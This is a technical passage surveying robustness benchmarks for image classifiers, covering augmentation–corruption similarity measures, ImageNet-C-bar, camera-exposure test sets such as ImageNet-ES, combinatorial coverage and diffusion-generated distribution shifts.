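Here f̂(x) is the network's description of image x, and D<sub>S</sub> is a fixed random sample of images. Two alterations are similar if their values of f are close.

An augmentation scheme produces many different alterations, so there is more than one way to measure its distance from a corruption. The obvious way is to compare averages:

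$$d_{\text{MMD}} = \left\lVert \bar{f}_{\text{scheme}} - \bar{f}_{\text{corruption}} \right\rVert$$

The bars mark averages of f, one over the scheme's alterations and the other over random versions of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues call the distance between these averages the maximal mean discrepancy (MMD) and found that it predicts errors poorly. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noise in training fell, MMD rose steadily, but the error stayed low until almost no noisy images were left. They explain this by saying that networks can memorise rare examples.

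Their alternative, the minimal sample distance (MSD), uses only the closest alteration in a large sample A from the scheme:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_{\text{corruption}} \right\rVert$$

In an invented example where each description has only two numbers, noise is always (4, 0) and blur is always (0, 4). The table gives the distance from noise for different training mixtures.

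| Share of noise in training | Distance between averages | Minimal sample distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 0 |
| 0% | 5.7 | 5.7 |

When 5% of training images are noisy, the distance between averages is almost as large as with no noise, but the network still trains on thousands of noisy images in a long run. MSD reflects this exposure, and it also suits varied schemes such as AugMix, which may occasionally come close to many corruptions without resembling any of them on average.

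MSD compares training augmentations with a test corruption, whereas the overlap score compares two test corruptions. To test whether MSD predicts errors, Mintun and colleagues used every possible combination of nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour, as 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 augmentation schemes. They trained a network with each scheme, measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, and estimated each distance from 100,000 sampled alterations.

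Mintun and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if ranking the schemes by either measure gives the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. According to their supplement, the correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, where it ranged from 0.65 for snow to 0.90 for impulse noise. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). These three also had the lowest correlations when they used a second network design to produce the descriptions.

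Mintun and colleagues suggest that the measure works poorly for brightness because brightness is a single property that varies a lot between photographs. Error on brightened images also differed by only about two percentage points between schemes, which left little to predict. The high correlations need some caution too, because all 512 schemes come from the same nine alterations and are far from being 512 independent tests.

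Published augmentation methods mostly fit the same pattern. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, is close to the noise corruptions. It is also close to glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so produces something like noise. A developer who excluded corruptions by name would probably miss the similarity to glass blur.

Inspecting a few augmented images would not reliably reveal their resemblance to the test corruptions either. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues restricted AugMix to a fixed list of alterations. AugMix normally generates about five million during training, but 1,000 chosen at random gave the same error on CIFAR-10-C. About 100 chosen for their similarity to the test corruptions gave slightly lower error than the full method, by around one point at most. Training on only the least similar alterations raised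 the error by about five points.

### Building ImageNet-C-bar

If AugMix and similar methods owe part of their success to resemblance, they should do worse on corruptions unlike those of ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. (Its symbol is a C with a bar over it.) They selected the corruptions as follows:

1. They adapted 30 filters and noise patterns from online collections, including warps, blurs and colour distortions. Each had ten strengths, all weak enough for a person to interpret the image.
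2. They grouped the strengths into sets of five, with roughly the same spread of errors as the five severities of ImageNet-C.
3. They sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each. A candidate qualified only if a network with standard training had an average error within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
4. For each new corruption in a candidate, they found the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, and they averaged the ten distances.
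5. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each one contributed to this average and kept the top ten.

For the distances they used MMD, because they were comparing one corruption with another and not a broad augmentation scheme with a corruption.

The third step matters because strong distortions tend to be far from everything else. Without a limit on difficulty, the procedure would mostly have picked the hardest corruptions at their highest strengths, and any method would have looked worse on the new set. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they could not choose corruptions that made particular methods look bad.

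The final ten are blue noise samples, plasma noise, checkerboard, concentric sine waves, single-frequency noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction, which imitates light bent by water. The same procedure for CIFAR-10 produced only five of these, plus circular motion blur, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl distortion and colour fringing. Which corruptions count as unlike ImageNet-C therefore depends on the images and on the network used to represent them.

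The distance measure can also overstate how much two corruptions differ. Mintun and colleagues note that the measured distance between blue noise samples and ImageNet-C's impulse noise is large, although the two are conceptually similar. They think this may be because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones.

### Results on the two benchmarks

The next table shows plain average error rates in per cent, not mCE, for ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. The last column, calculated from the published figures, compares each network with one given standard training. It shows the reduction in error on ImageNet-C-bar as a share of the reduction on ImageNet-C.

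| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| SIN+IN | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every augmentation method has a higher error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, while standard training has a slightly lower one. Patch Gaussian's error rises the most. It is 5.7 points below AutoAugment's on ImageNet-C but 0.9 points above it on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix also does worse than ANT on ImageNet-C but better on ImageNet-C-bar. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix has the lowest error on both benchmarks, although its improvement over standard training shrinks by nearly half on ImageNet-C-bar.

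The figures for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are less comparable than the others because they come from one published network each, with different training settings. The other figures are averages over five runs.

The ranking also reverses on small images. Patch Gaussian has a lower error than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C (17.0% against 19.4%) but a higher error on the new CIFAR-10 corruptions (23.8% against 21.0%). Half of these new corruptions differ from the ImageNet ones, so this is better evidence than a second run on the same test set would be. Patch Gaussian lowers the error on blue noise samples from 42.9% to 9.0% but raises it on colour fringing from 42.9% to 59.5%.

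But ImageNet-C-bar has only ten corruptions, and its averages also depend on a few of them. Every method improved on blue noise samples, and AutoAugment had the largest improvement on checkerboard. When Mintun and colleagues recalculated the averages without those two corruptions, AutoAugment had 57.3% error, Patch Gaussian 57.2% and standard training 57.4%. AutoAugment lost its lead over Patch Gaussian, and both lost nearly all of their benefit. AugMix still improved on standard training by about three points.

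The gains from DeepAugment with AugMix are just as uneven. It cuts error from 79.0% to 48.0% on single-frequency noise but only from 76.7% to 74.3% on inverse sparkles.

Three methods (SIN+IN, ANT and DeepAugment) did worse than standard training on Laugros and colleagues' border and obstruction corruptions. They also do worse on checkerboard, whose pattern hides parts of the picture. AugMix again does no worse than standard training. The two studies share some published networks, so they are not fully independent, but they used different test images.

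### Robustness that carries over

One objection is that ImageNet-C-bar might simply be harder for any robust network. Mintun and colleagues checked this with five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation:

| Network | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt trained on loosely labelled images | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| ResNeSt | 44.4% | 41.6% |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
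| Noisy Student | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |

All five networks keep more than nine-tenths of their lead over the standard ResNet-50, and three increase it. This makes resemblance between augmentations and test corruptions a more likely explanation than general difficulty. The result does not prove that explanation, because these networks also differ from the augmented ones in design and training.

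AugMix and DeepAugment clearly beat standard training on corruptions that nobody had chosen to suit them. Mintun and colleagues suggest that varied augmentation schemes generalise better because they are more likely to include something similar to an unfamiliar corruption. The results table mostly supports this, since AutoAugment, AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half of their improvement, while Patch Gaussian, which adds only noise, keeps an eighth.

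SIN+IN fits less well. Its painted textures vary widely and look like none of the corruptions, but it keeps only a third of its improvement. Mintun and colleagues suspect that it mainly helps against high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set. Its improvements on sine waves and single-frequency noise are consistent with this.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue instead that an augmentation improves robustness to many kinds of shift if it sometimes produces images very close to the originals, whatever the test corruptions look like. Their best evidence is DeepAugment, which produced almost no images near the originals on CIFAR-10 and slightly raised the error on CIFAR-10-C, from 30.5% to 31.9%. On ImageNet, it produced many images near the originals and lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 69.4%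 to 56.7%.

Their further claim that denser coverage gives larger gains has weaker support, because PixMix, which also mixes images, produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix but had lower errors on both CIFAR-10 corruption sets. The two explanations are compatible, but neither accounts for all of the results.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers that report both benchmarks still find a gap for many augmentation methods, but some methods gain more on the new corruptions than on the old. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested many training schemes on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This selection of their results gives accuracies in per cent, so higher is better:

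| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 70.5 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Random Erasing | 72.9 | 78.4 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Random Erasing with noise | 85.0 | 81.4 | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| Mixup with CutMix | 74.6 | 80.3 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 82.5 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| Siedel and colleagues' method | 91.4 | 86.1 | 49.3 | 44.7 |

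Random Erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, raises accuracy by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C but by 7.9 on CIFAR-10-C-bar. The reason is probably again that the corruptions resemble the augmentation, since CIFAR-10-C-bar includes lines, sparkles and a checkerboard, which also cover parts of the image. So a set of corruptions unlike ImageNet-C can still resemble an augmentation used in training.

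Excluding only exact matches between training noise and test corruptions is too weak a rule. Siedel and colleagues left every type of noise that occurs in either test set out of training, but adding the remaining types to Random Erasing still raised accuracy by 12.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 3.0 on CIFAR-10-C-bar. On TinyImageNet, however, the noise raised accuracy by about 1.2 points on both test sets.

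The choice of benchmark also determines whether AugMix beats the combination of Mixup and CutMix, which blends two training images or pastes part of one into the other. On TinyImageNet, AugMix leads by 5.8 points on the old corruptions and trails by 4.2 on the new ones. Siedel and colleagues' own method, which combines computer-generated images, painted textures and random alterations, beats every other scheme in the table on all four sets. It improves TinyImageNet results by 24.6 points on the old corruptions and 13.7 on the new ones.

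The standard network on TinyImageNet does 6.4 points better on the new corruptions than on the old ones. The raw difference between the two scores is therefore a poor measure of lost robustness, and improvement over standard training is a better one. Mintun and colleagues matched the difficulty of the two benchmarks only for particular networks. *Later Is Better* (2026), which tests vision transformers at severity 5, describes ImageNet-C-bar as one of two "harder" corruption suites.

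*Suppress and Diversify* gives mCE for ImageNet networks, where lower is better. TrivialAugment applies simple random alterations to the training images.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 |

Of these, TrivialAugment ranks first on ImageNet-C but third on ImageNet-C-bar, where Mixup leads by 3.4 points. AugMix improves slightly more on the new corruptions than on the old ones, which it did not do in the 2021 results.

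The paper's own method keeps the early parts of a network that respond most steadily to altered images. Across the 11 ImageNet networks in the main comparison, it lowers mCE by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. All 11 improve on ImageNet-C, while four get slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar.

A modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimisation shows the opposite pattern. It improves the ResNet-50 in the same paper by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 points on ImageNet-C-bar, so a gap is common but does not always appear.

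Scores on the new corruptions are not always comparable between papers. Yoo and Yoon report 8.1% error on CIFAR-10-C-bar for a network with standard training, while Mintun and colleagues report 27.1% for the same design. Such a large difference suggests that the test images or corruption strengths differed. Mintun and colleagues apply corruptions in memory and warn that loading corrupted images from compressed files can change the results, especially for high-frequency corruptions.

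### Validation and test corruptions

Mintun and colleagues compare developing robust classifiers to ordinary machine learning, with augmentations as the training examples and corruptions as the test examples. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption and several augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic alterations. With so few examples, a developer can easily fit a method to the test without meaning to.

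They propose splitting the corruptions into a validation set and a test set that are unlike each other. Developers use the first to compare methods and adjust settings, and the second to measure the finished classifier. Both sets can use the same photographs, since only the types of corruption need to differ. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning would not work well as the validation set, because they resemble the main 15.

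Given the scores in *Suppress and Diversify*, for example, a developer who used ImageNet-C for validation would choose TrivialAugment over Mixup and AugMix, then report its ImageNet-C-bar score of 75.5. If the developer switched to Mixup after seeing Mixup's score of 71.4, the test set would become a second validation set, and an unbiased score would require new corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar has been public since 2021, so it may have influenced later methods.

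A split must also account for the training augmentations. If a method erases parts of its training images, a test set full of covered objects is no longer unfamiliar to the model, however different it is from ImageNet-C. MSD can help to find such cases, but it correlates weakly with error on brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, so a large distance does not guarantee high error. A corruption far from ImageNet-C may still be irrelevant to a particular camera. Plasma noise and sparkles are in the benchmark because they are unusual, and most cameras will never produce them.

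## Varying real light and camera settings

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar both alter finished photographs. By then a camera has already turned light into pixels, usually with settings that suited the scene. Many real faults arise earlier, when too much or too little light reaches the sensor. Three camera settings affect this stage:

- **ISO** is the sensitivity of the sensor. A higher value makes the image brighter but can add noise.
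- **Shutter speed** is the time for which the sensor collects light. A longer time makes the image brighter but blurs anything that moves.
- **Aperture** is the width of the lens opening. A wide opening lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. Photographers give it as an f-number, and smaller numbers mean wider openings.

For a given scene, the brightness of the image is roughly proportional to

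$$\frac{\text{ISO} \times t}{N^2}$$

where t is the shutter time in seconds and N is the f-number. Very different settings can therefore produce similar brightness. ISO 250 with a quarter of a second and f/9.0 gives 0.77, and ISO 16,000 with a thousandth of a second and f/5.0 gives 0.64. But the sensor receives about 77 times as much light with the first setting, so the second image will be much noisier. Brightening or darkening a finished file doesn't recreate this difference, and it can't restore detail in areas that the sensor recorded as pure white or black.

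### How ImageNet-ES works

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a test set called ImageNet-ES (for "environment and sensor") by varying real light and camera settings. They showed 2,000 photographs from the 200 categories of TinyImageNet on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen, with two ceiling lamps either on or off.

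Half of the photographs form the test split, which uses these values:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| ISO | 250, 2,000, 16,000 |
| Shutter speed | 1/4, 1/60, 1/1,000 second |
| Aperture | f/5.0, f/9.0, f/16 |
| Ceiling lamps | on, off |

The camera values combine into 27 manual settings. Baek and colleagues also took five shots per lighting with auto exposure, in which the camera adjusts its settings automatically. The manual and auto-exposure shots add up to 64 captures of each photograph. The other 1,000 photographs form a validation split with its own 64 manual settings, and the two splits together have 202,000 captures.

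By the formula above, the brightest of the 27 settings is about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. Some captures have therefore lost most of the picture before any classifier receives them.

### How much the settings change the score

These are some of the published accuracies, in per cent. EfficientNet-B3 is a small network, SwinV2-B is larger, and OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g are very large networks trained on web images.

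| Network | Original photographs | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

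A developer could report 32%, 50% or 80% accuracy for the same ResNet-50, depending on which captures the average includes. DINOv2-g leads it by 52 points on auto exposure, 29 on the manual average and 14 at the best settings.

The networks' ranking changes less than their scores. All 11 networks in the study rank in the same order on auto exposure and on the manual average, but three pairs change places at the best settings. EfficientNet-B3 beats SwinV2-B on auto exposure (62.0% against 60.1%) but loses to it at the best settings (86.8% against 89.0%), and OpenCLIP overtakes DINOv2 in both sizes tested. The best-setting scores are slightly too high, because Baek and colleagues used accuracy on the test images to pick the settings.

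Surprisingly, auto exposure did worse than the average manual setting for most networks. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers design auto exposure to please human viewers. The dark room may also have contributed, since dark surroundings can make a light meter's reading of a screen inaccurate. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

### Grid averages and deployment averages

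A classifier's accuracy in use is a weighted average over the conditions it meets:

$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_{s} w_s A_s$$

Here A<sub>s</sub> is the accuracy under condition s, and w<sub>s</sub> is the share of pictures taken under that condition. The manual average in ImageNet-ES gives each of its 54 combinations of camera setting and lighting a weight of 1/54. In a dim room, few cameras would take as many pictures at ISO 250, 1/1,000 second and f/16 as at settings that expose the picture well.

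Average accuracy depends heavily on how much weight each camera setting gets. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 got 79.0% on its five best settings and only 4.5% on its five worst. With the lamps off, it got 78.5% and 6.2%. If these are group averages, as they appear to be, accuracy on the other 17 settings was about 55%. Leaving out the five worst settings would then raise the average over manual settings from 50% to about 60%. On pictures from a hypothetical inspection camera that used the five best settings 90% of the time and the five worst 10% of the time, ResNet-50 would get about 71%.

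Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points when the camera kept the same manual setting, but by only 2.4 to 4.4 points under auto exposure, which adjusts to the light. Auto exposure is closer to how most phones work, but a fixed industrial camera may keep the same settings all day, so it needs to be tested under more varied lighting.

### Digital augmentation and real exposure

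Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, training the already trained network a little further, to test whether digital augmentation helps with real changes of exposure. They used the original images from the validation split, and in half of the experiments they replaced half of these images with studio captures. The table gives percentage accuracy on the same 200 categories for both benchmarks.

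| Augmentation in fine-tuning | Studio captures included | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | no | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same with simple colour changes | no | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same with AugMix and DeepAugment | no | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops and flips | yes | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| The same with simple colour changes | yes | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| The same with AugMix and DeepAugment | yes | 57.9 | 53.7 |

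Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3 points. The same combination kept about half of its benefit on the dissimilar digital corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar. The 1.3-point loss is small for a test built on 1,000 photographs, but the combination clearly did not produce a gain like the one on ImageNet-C.

The separately trained ResNet-50 in the earlier table, which also used AugMix and DeepAugment, suggests the opposite. It beat the plain ResNet-50 by 21 points on auto exposure and 11 on the manual average. But Baek and colleagues list it as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than the plain network's training set, so the extra images may explain some of its lead. Fine-tuning on 1,000 photographs may also be too brief to show the effect an augmentation can have over a full training run. Neither result settles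 whether these augmentations help with real changes in exposure.

Training on studio captures raised ImageNet-ES accuracy by 4 to 6 points. But those captures came from the same camera, screen and room as the test images, so the gain is weak evidence of general robustness, just as it would be if a model were trained and tested on the same kind of noise. ImageNet-C provides better evidence. There, the captures added a little under one point when used with crops and flips alone, and half a point when used with AugMix and DeepAugment.

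### Printed photographs under six lightings

A screen is a poor substitute for most objects because it gives off its own light and is flat. Baek and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest using printed photographs or real objects. Because the screen is flat, changing the aperture can't blur the background. The screen is also still, so a slow shutter speed brightens the image without adding motion blur.

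In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed prints instead of a screen. Their set, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses the same 1,000 test photographs, printed on A4 sheets, and the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots. Six lightings, which differ in strength and direction, bring the total to 192,000 captures. They left out the lamps-off condition because the prints came out black in the captures.

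This table compares the two test sets, with accuracies in per cent averaged over 12 networks. The average on the original photographs was 90.7%.

| Captures used | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Average of the 27 manual settings | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| One fixed setting for all networks and both sets | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| The capture with the network's most confident answer | 85.6 | 59.8 |
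| The best capture for each photograph and network | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Average accuracy across the manual settings is higher than accuracy with auto exposure on the screen, but well below it on the prints. Much of this difference comes from the fastest shutter speed, 1/1,000 second. A glowing screen still gives the camera enough light at that speed, but a print reflects too little. With ResNet-18, a small network, a randomly chosen setting at that speed gave 42.5% accuracy on the screen and 0.6% on the prints, about what guessing among 200 categories would give.

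A third of the manual settings use this shutter speed, 1/1,000 second. Without them, ResNet-18's average on the prints would rise from 9.2% to about 13.5%, roughly level with its 13.1% on auto exposure. So for this network, whether manual settings look worse than automatic ones depends on the builder's decision to include that speed.

Some networks also change rank between the two sets. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix ranks ninth of 12 on the screen and fifth on the prints, with either auto exposure or the manual average. With auto exposure, its accuracy on the prints is 36.2%, about double the plain ResNet-50's 17.6%. It also beats SwinV2-B on the prints, where SwinV2-B reaches 30.8%, but SwinV2-B is more accurate on the screen.

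The last two rows of the table show how much of the error comes from the camera. Choosing the capture with the most confident prediction out of 27 raised accuracy on prints from 34.2% to 59.8% without changing the networks. The final row is an upper limit that no working system could reach without knowing the labels. Having 27 attempts at each photograph also allows for lucky guesses, which may be why the screen average in that row is higher than accuracy on the originals.

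The automatic scores varied little across lightings. In *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of a version of CLIP on prints ranged only from 34.9% to 39.4% across the six lightings. Moving from the screen to the prints made a larger difference, lowering average accuracy from 49.0% to 37.7%.

Im and colleagues also tested whether digital changes could replace changes to the camera. They used seven methods that adapt CLIP to each test image using altered copies of it. Including copies with different hue, saturation and brightness lowered the accuracy of all seven methods on the screen images by 0.3 to 8.1 points and had little effect on the prints. Choosing among the 27 real captures raised the accuracy of unadapted CLIP to 82.5% on the screen and 61.1% on the prints.

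They conclude that digital changes can't fully reproduce the effects of a sensor. Their results show that editing a badly exposed picture is no substitute for taking a better one, but not that testing with digital brightness changes would rank networks differently from testing with real exposures.

Both datasets use the same camera model and the same test photographs, so they are not independent evidence about cameras in general. Prints are also flat, and neither dataset varies weather, viewpoint or background. Someone building a test set needs generated images or new photographs to vary those.

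### Counting combinations of conditions

ImageNet-ES tests every combination of its factors' values, 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 in total. Adding another factor with three values would triple that number. Software testers have the same problem, and one of their solutions is pairwise testing, which aims for a test set that includes every combination of values for every pair of parts in a system (*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, 2023).

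A more general measure counts combinations of any chosen size t. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a set:

$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{\text{different valid combinations of } t \text{ values in the set}}{\text{all valid combinations of } t \text{ values}}$$

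The word "valid" excludes combinations that can't occur. For ImageNet-ES there are 27 pairs of camera values and 18 pairs of a camera value with a lighting, or 45 in total. Nine settings are enough to cover them all:

| | 1/4 second | 1/60 second | 1/1,000 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 250 | f/5.0, lamps on | f/9.0, lamps on | f/16, lamps off |
| ISO 2,000 | f/9.0, lamps off | f/16, lamps on | f/5.0, lamps on |
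| ISO 16,000 | f/16, lamps on | f/5.0, lamps off | f/9.0, lamps on |

Every aperture occurs once in each row and each column, and every camera value occurs with the lamps both on and off. The nine settings cover every pair of values, 36 of the 81 combinations of three values (44%) and 9 of the 54 cells in the full grid (17%). For the six lightings of ImageNet-ES-Diverse, 18 settings out of the 162 in the full grid could cover every pair.

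Covering all pairs can still miss an important failure. The nine settings include the darkest exposure but not the brightest, which combines ISO 16,000, 1/4 second and f/5.0. A network that fails only on that exposure would look reliable. The lamps are also on in six settings and off in three, so a plain average would give lamps-on results twice the weight of lamps-off results.

Im and colleagues' camera-control results show why the spread of camera settings matters more than their number. They had a CLIP network take its most confident answer from photos captured at a limited set of settings. On the prints, six settings from different parts of the grid gave 61.8% accuracy, while six random settings gave 55.4%. It took 12 random settings to match the six spread-out ones. Eighteen settings that left out the slowest shutter speed gave only 54.4%. The experiment tested how to choose an exposure,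 so it doesn't directly measure how well a small test set estimates a robustness score.

Another measure, by Lanus and colleagues, compares two datasets by finding combinations that are in one but missing from the other. A builder could use it to find conditions in a camera's records that a test set lacks. The result depends on how the builder groups continuous values. For instance, the two splits of ImageNet-ES have no ISO value in common, so a strict count would treat every ISO setting in the test split as new, even though ISO 200 in one split is almost the same as ISO 250 in the other.

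*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) uses combinatorial coverage to select MNIST test sets that put more stress on a classifier. It also answers earlier criticism of such measures. However, handwritten digits are a limited test, and the measure records only whether a combination occurs, not how common or harmful it is.

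### Choosing factors by their cause

A coverage figure counts only the factors on its list, so someone who never thinks of compression can reach 100% without testing it. The taxonomy by Becker and colleagues is useful for checking the list because it sorts image faults by source as well as by appearance. The four sources are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, and data transfer. Blur, for example, can come from out-of-focus optics, movement during the exposure or smoothing by the camera's software, and each of these depends on different conditions.

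The taxonomy combines these causes with visual effects into 12 groups. The 15 main corruptions of ImageNet-C fall into eight of them. The other four groups, which ImageNet-C lacks, are colour and white balance, obstruction, failures in data transfer, and faults that develop over time in video. The lack of obstruction corruptions fits the results of Laugros and colleagues, whose border and obstruction corruptions did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C.

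Unlike ImageNet-C, ImageNet-ES varies the environment and the sensor together, but it doesn't vary the camera's processing or data transfer. Someone building a test set could vary one factor from each stage, such as lamp strength, shutter speed and JPEG quality. Three values for each factor give 27 combinations, or nine if it is enough to include every pair of values from different factors. Real cameras compress images after the exposure, so software can apply the compression to existing photographs and no new ones are needed.

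Becker and colleagues assign each fault to one main cause and describe this as a convention, since many real faults have several causes. The same dark picture might come from a weak lamp, a fast shutter or a software setting. They tried the taxonomy on object detectors, so it is still unknown how well it predicts the errors of image classifiers.

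## Generating new contexts, weather and styles

Researchers now use text-to-image diffusion models, which produce an image from a written description called a prompt, to put a pelican on a beach or cover a jeep in snow. Corruption programs and camera settings can't make these changes. A generated shift is a change of weather, style, background or other context made with such a model.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, in amounts ranging from a trace to enough to hide the picture completely. The model learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, often over 50 or 100 steps. The prompt affects every estimate, so a picture that fits the prompt gradually appears. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so changing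 the seed gives a different picture for the same prompt.

The prompt also supplies the label. An image generated from "a photo of a pelican in the snow" is labelled "pelican" without anyone checking it. But it may show no recognisable pelican or no snow, or it may differ from the training photographs in ways the prompt didn't specify.

### Matching the original photographs

Differences that the prompt did not request can affect accuracy more than the intended shift. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) generated pictures with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". An ImageNet classifier got only 2% of them right, mainly because the plates were almost all empty, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. With generated plates that looked more like ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without any shift, 75% in the grass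 and 6% when the plates were empty. Vendrow and colleagues confirmed the explanation with real photographs of full and empty plates, on a table and in grass.

They got the closer match with textual inversion, a method that teaches a diffusion model a new word. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. Textual inversion leaves the model unchanged and looks for the list v that gives the best noise estimates on training photographs of one class:

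$$v_{\text{class}} = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_t, t, v)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is a photograph with noise added up to step t, ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it. The new word can then replace the class name in an ordinary prompt.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method for its Continuous Nuisance Shift Benchmark. On unshifted images of 100 randomly chosen classes, a ResNet-50 got 68% right when the prompts used the class names and 74% when they used the learned words. The learned words also brought the generated images closer to ImageNet, though a gap remains. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ, fell from 33.8 to 27.1.

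### Sliders for severity

Adding "in the snow" to a prompt gives a picture with snow, but no control over how much. It often rearranges the scene as well, so the pictures with and without snow differ in more than the weather. CNS-Bench increases one shift gradually while keeping the layout similar. For each class and shift, Dünkel and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that pushes the diffusion model from, say, ordinary pictures of foxes towards pictures of foxes in heavy snow.
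2. They added the adapter to the model's own weights θ, multiplied by an adjustable severity s:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

3. They generated images from the same seed at severities 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, where 0 means no shift.
4. They switched the adapter on only for the last 75% of the noise-removal steps, because the early steps determine the layout.

The benchmark has 14 shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six are atmospheric conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). With 100 classes, this required 1,400 adapters, one for each combination of class and shift.

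The severity numbers are only a rough guide to how visible the shift is. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at severity 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. When Dünkel and colleagues raised the severity by half a step, the image matched the description of the shift more closely in 73% of cases, as measured by CLIP. Many images at the low severities are therefore almost unshifted, and an average over all severities understates the effect of a clearly visible shift. For example, one ResNet-50 loses 18 points of accuracy at severity 2.5 but only 6 points on average.

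Adapters can also be added together. Dünkel and colleagues show an example that combines snow with a cartoon style, but the benchmark applies one shift at a time.

### Removing images that no longer show the object

A strong adapter can add so much snow that a fox in the image is no longer visible. If a classifier then labels the image "snowplow", the error isn't meaningful, so such images should be removed. An existing filter uses CLIP to measure how well each image matches its class name. Dünkel and colleagues use four checks and remove any image that fails at least two. Two checks compare the image with text, one using the class name alone and the other using the class name with the shift. The other two compare the image with its unshifted version, one using CLIP and the other DINOv2.

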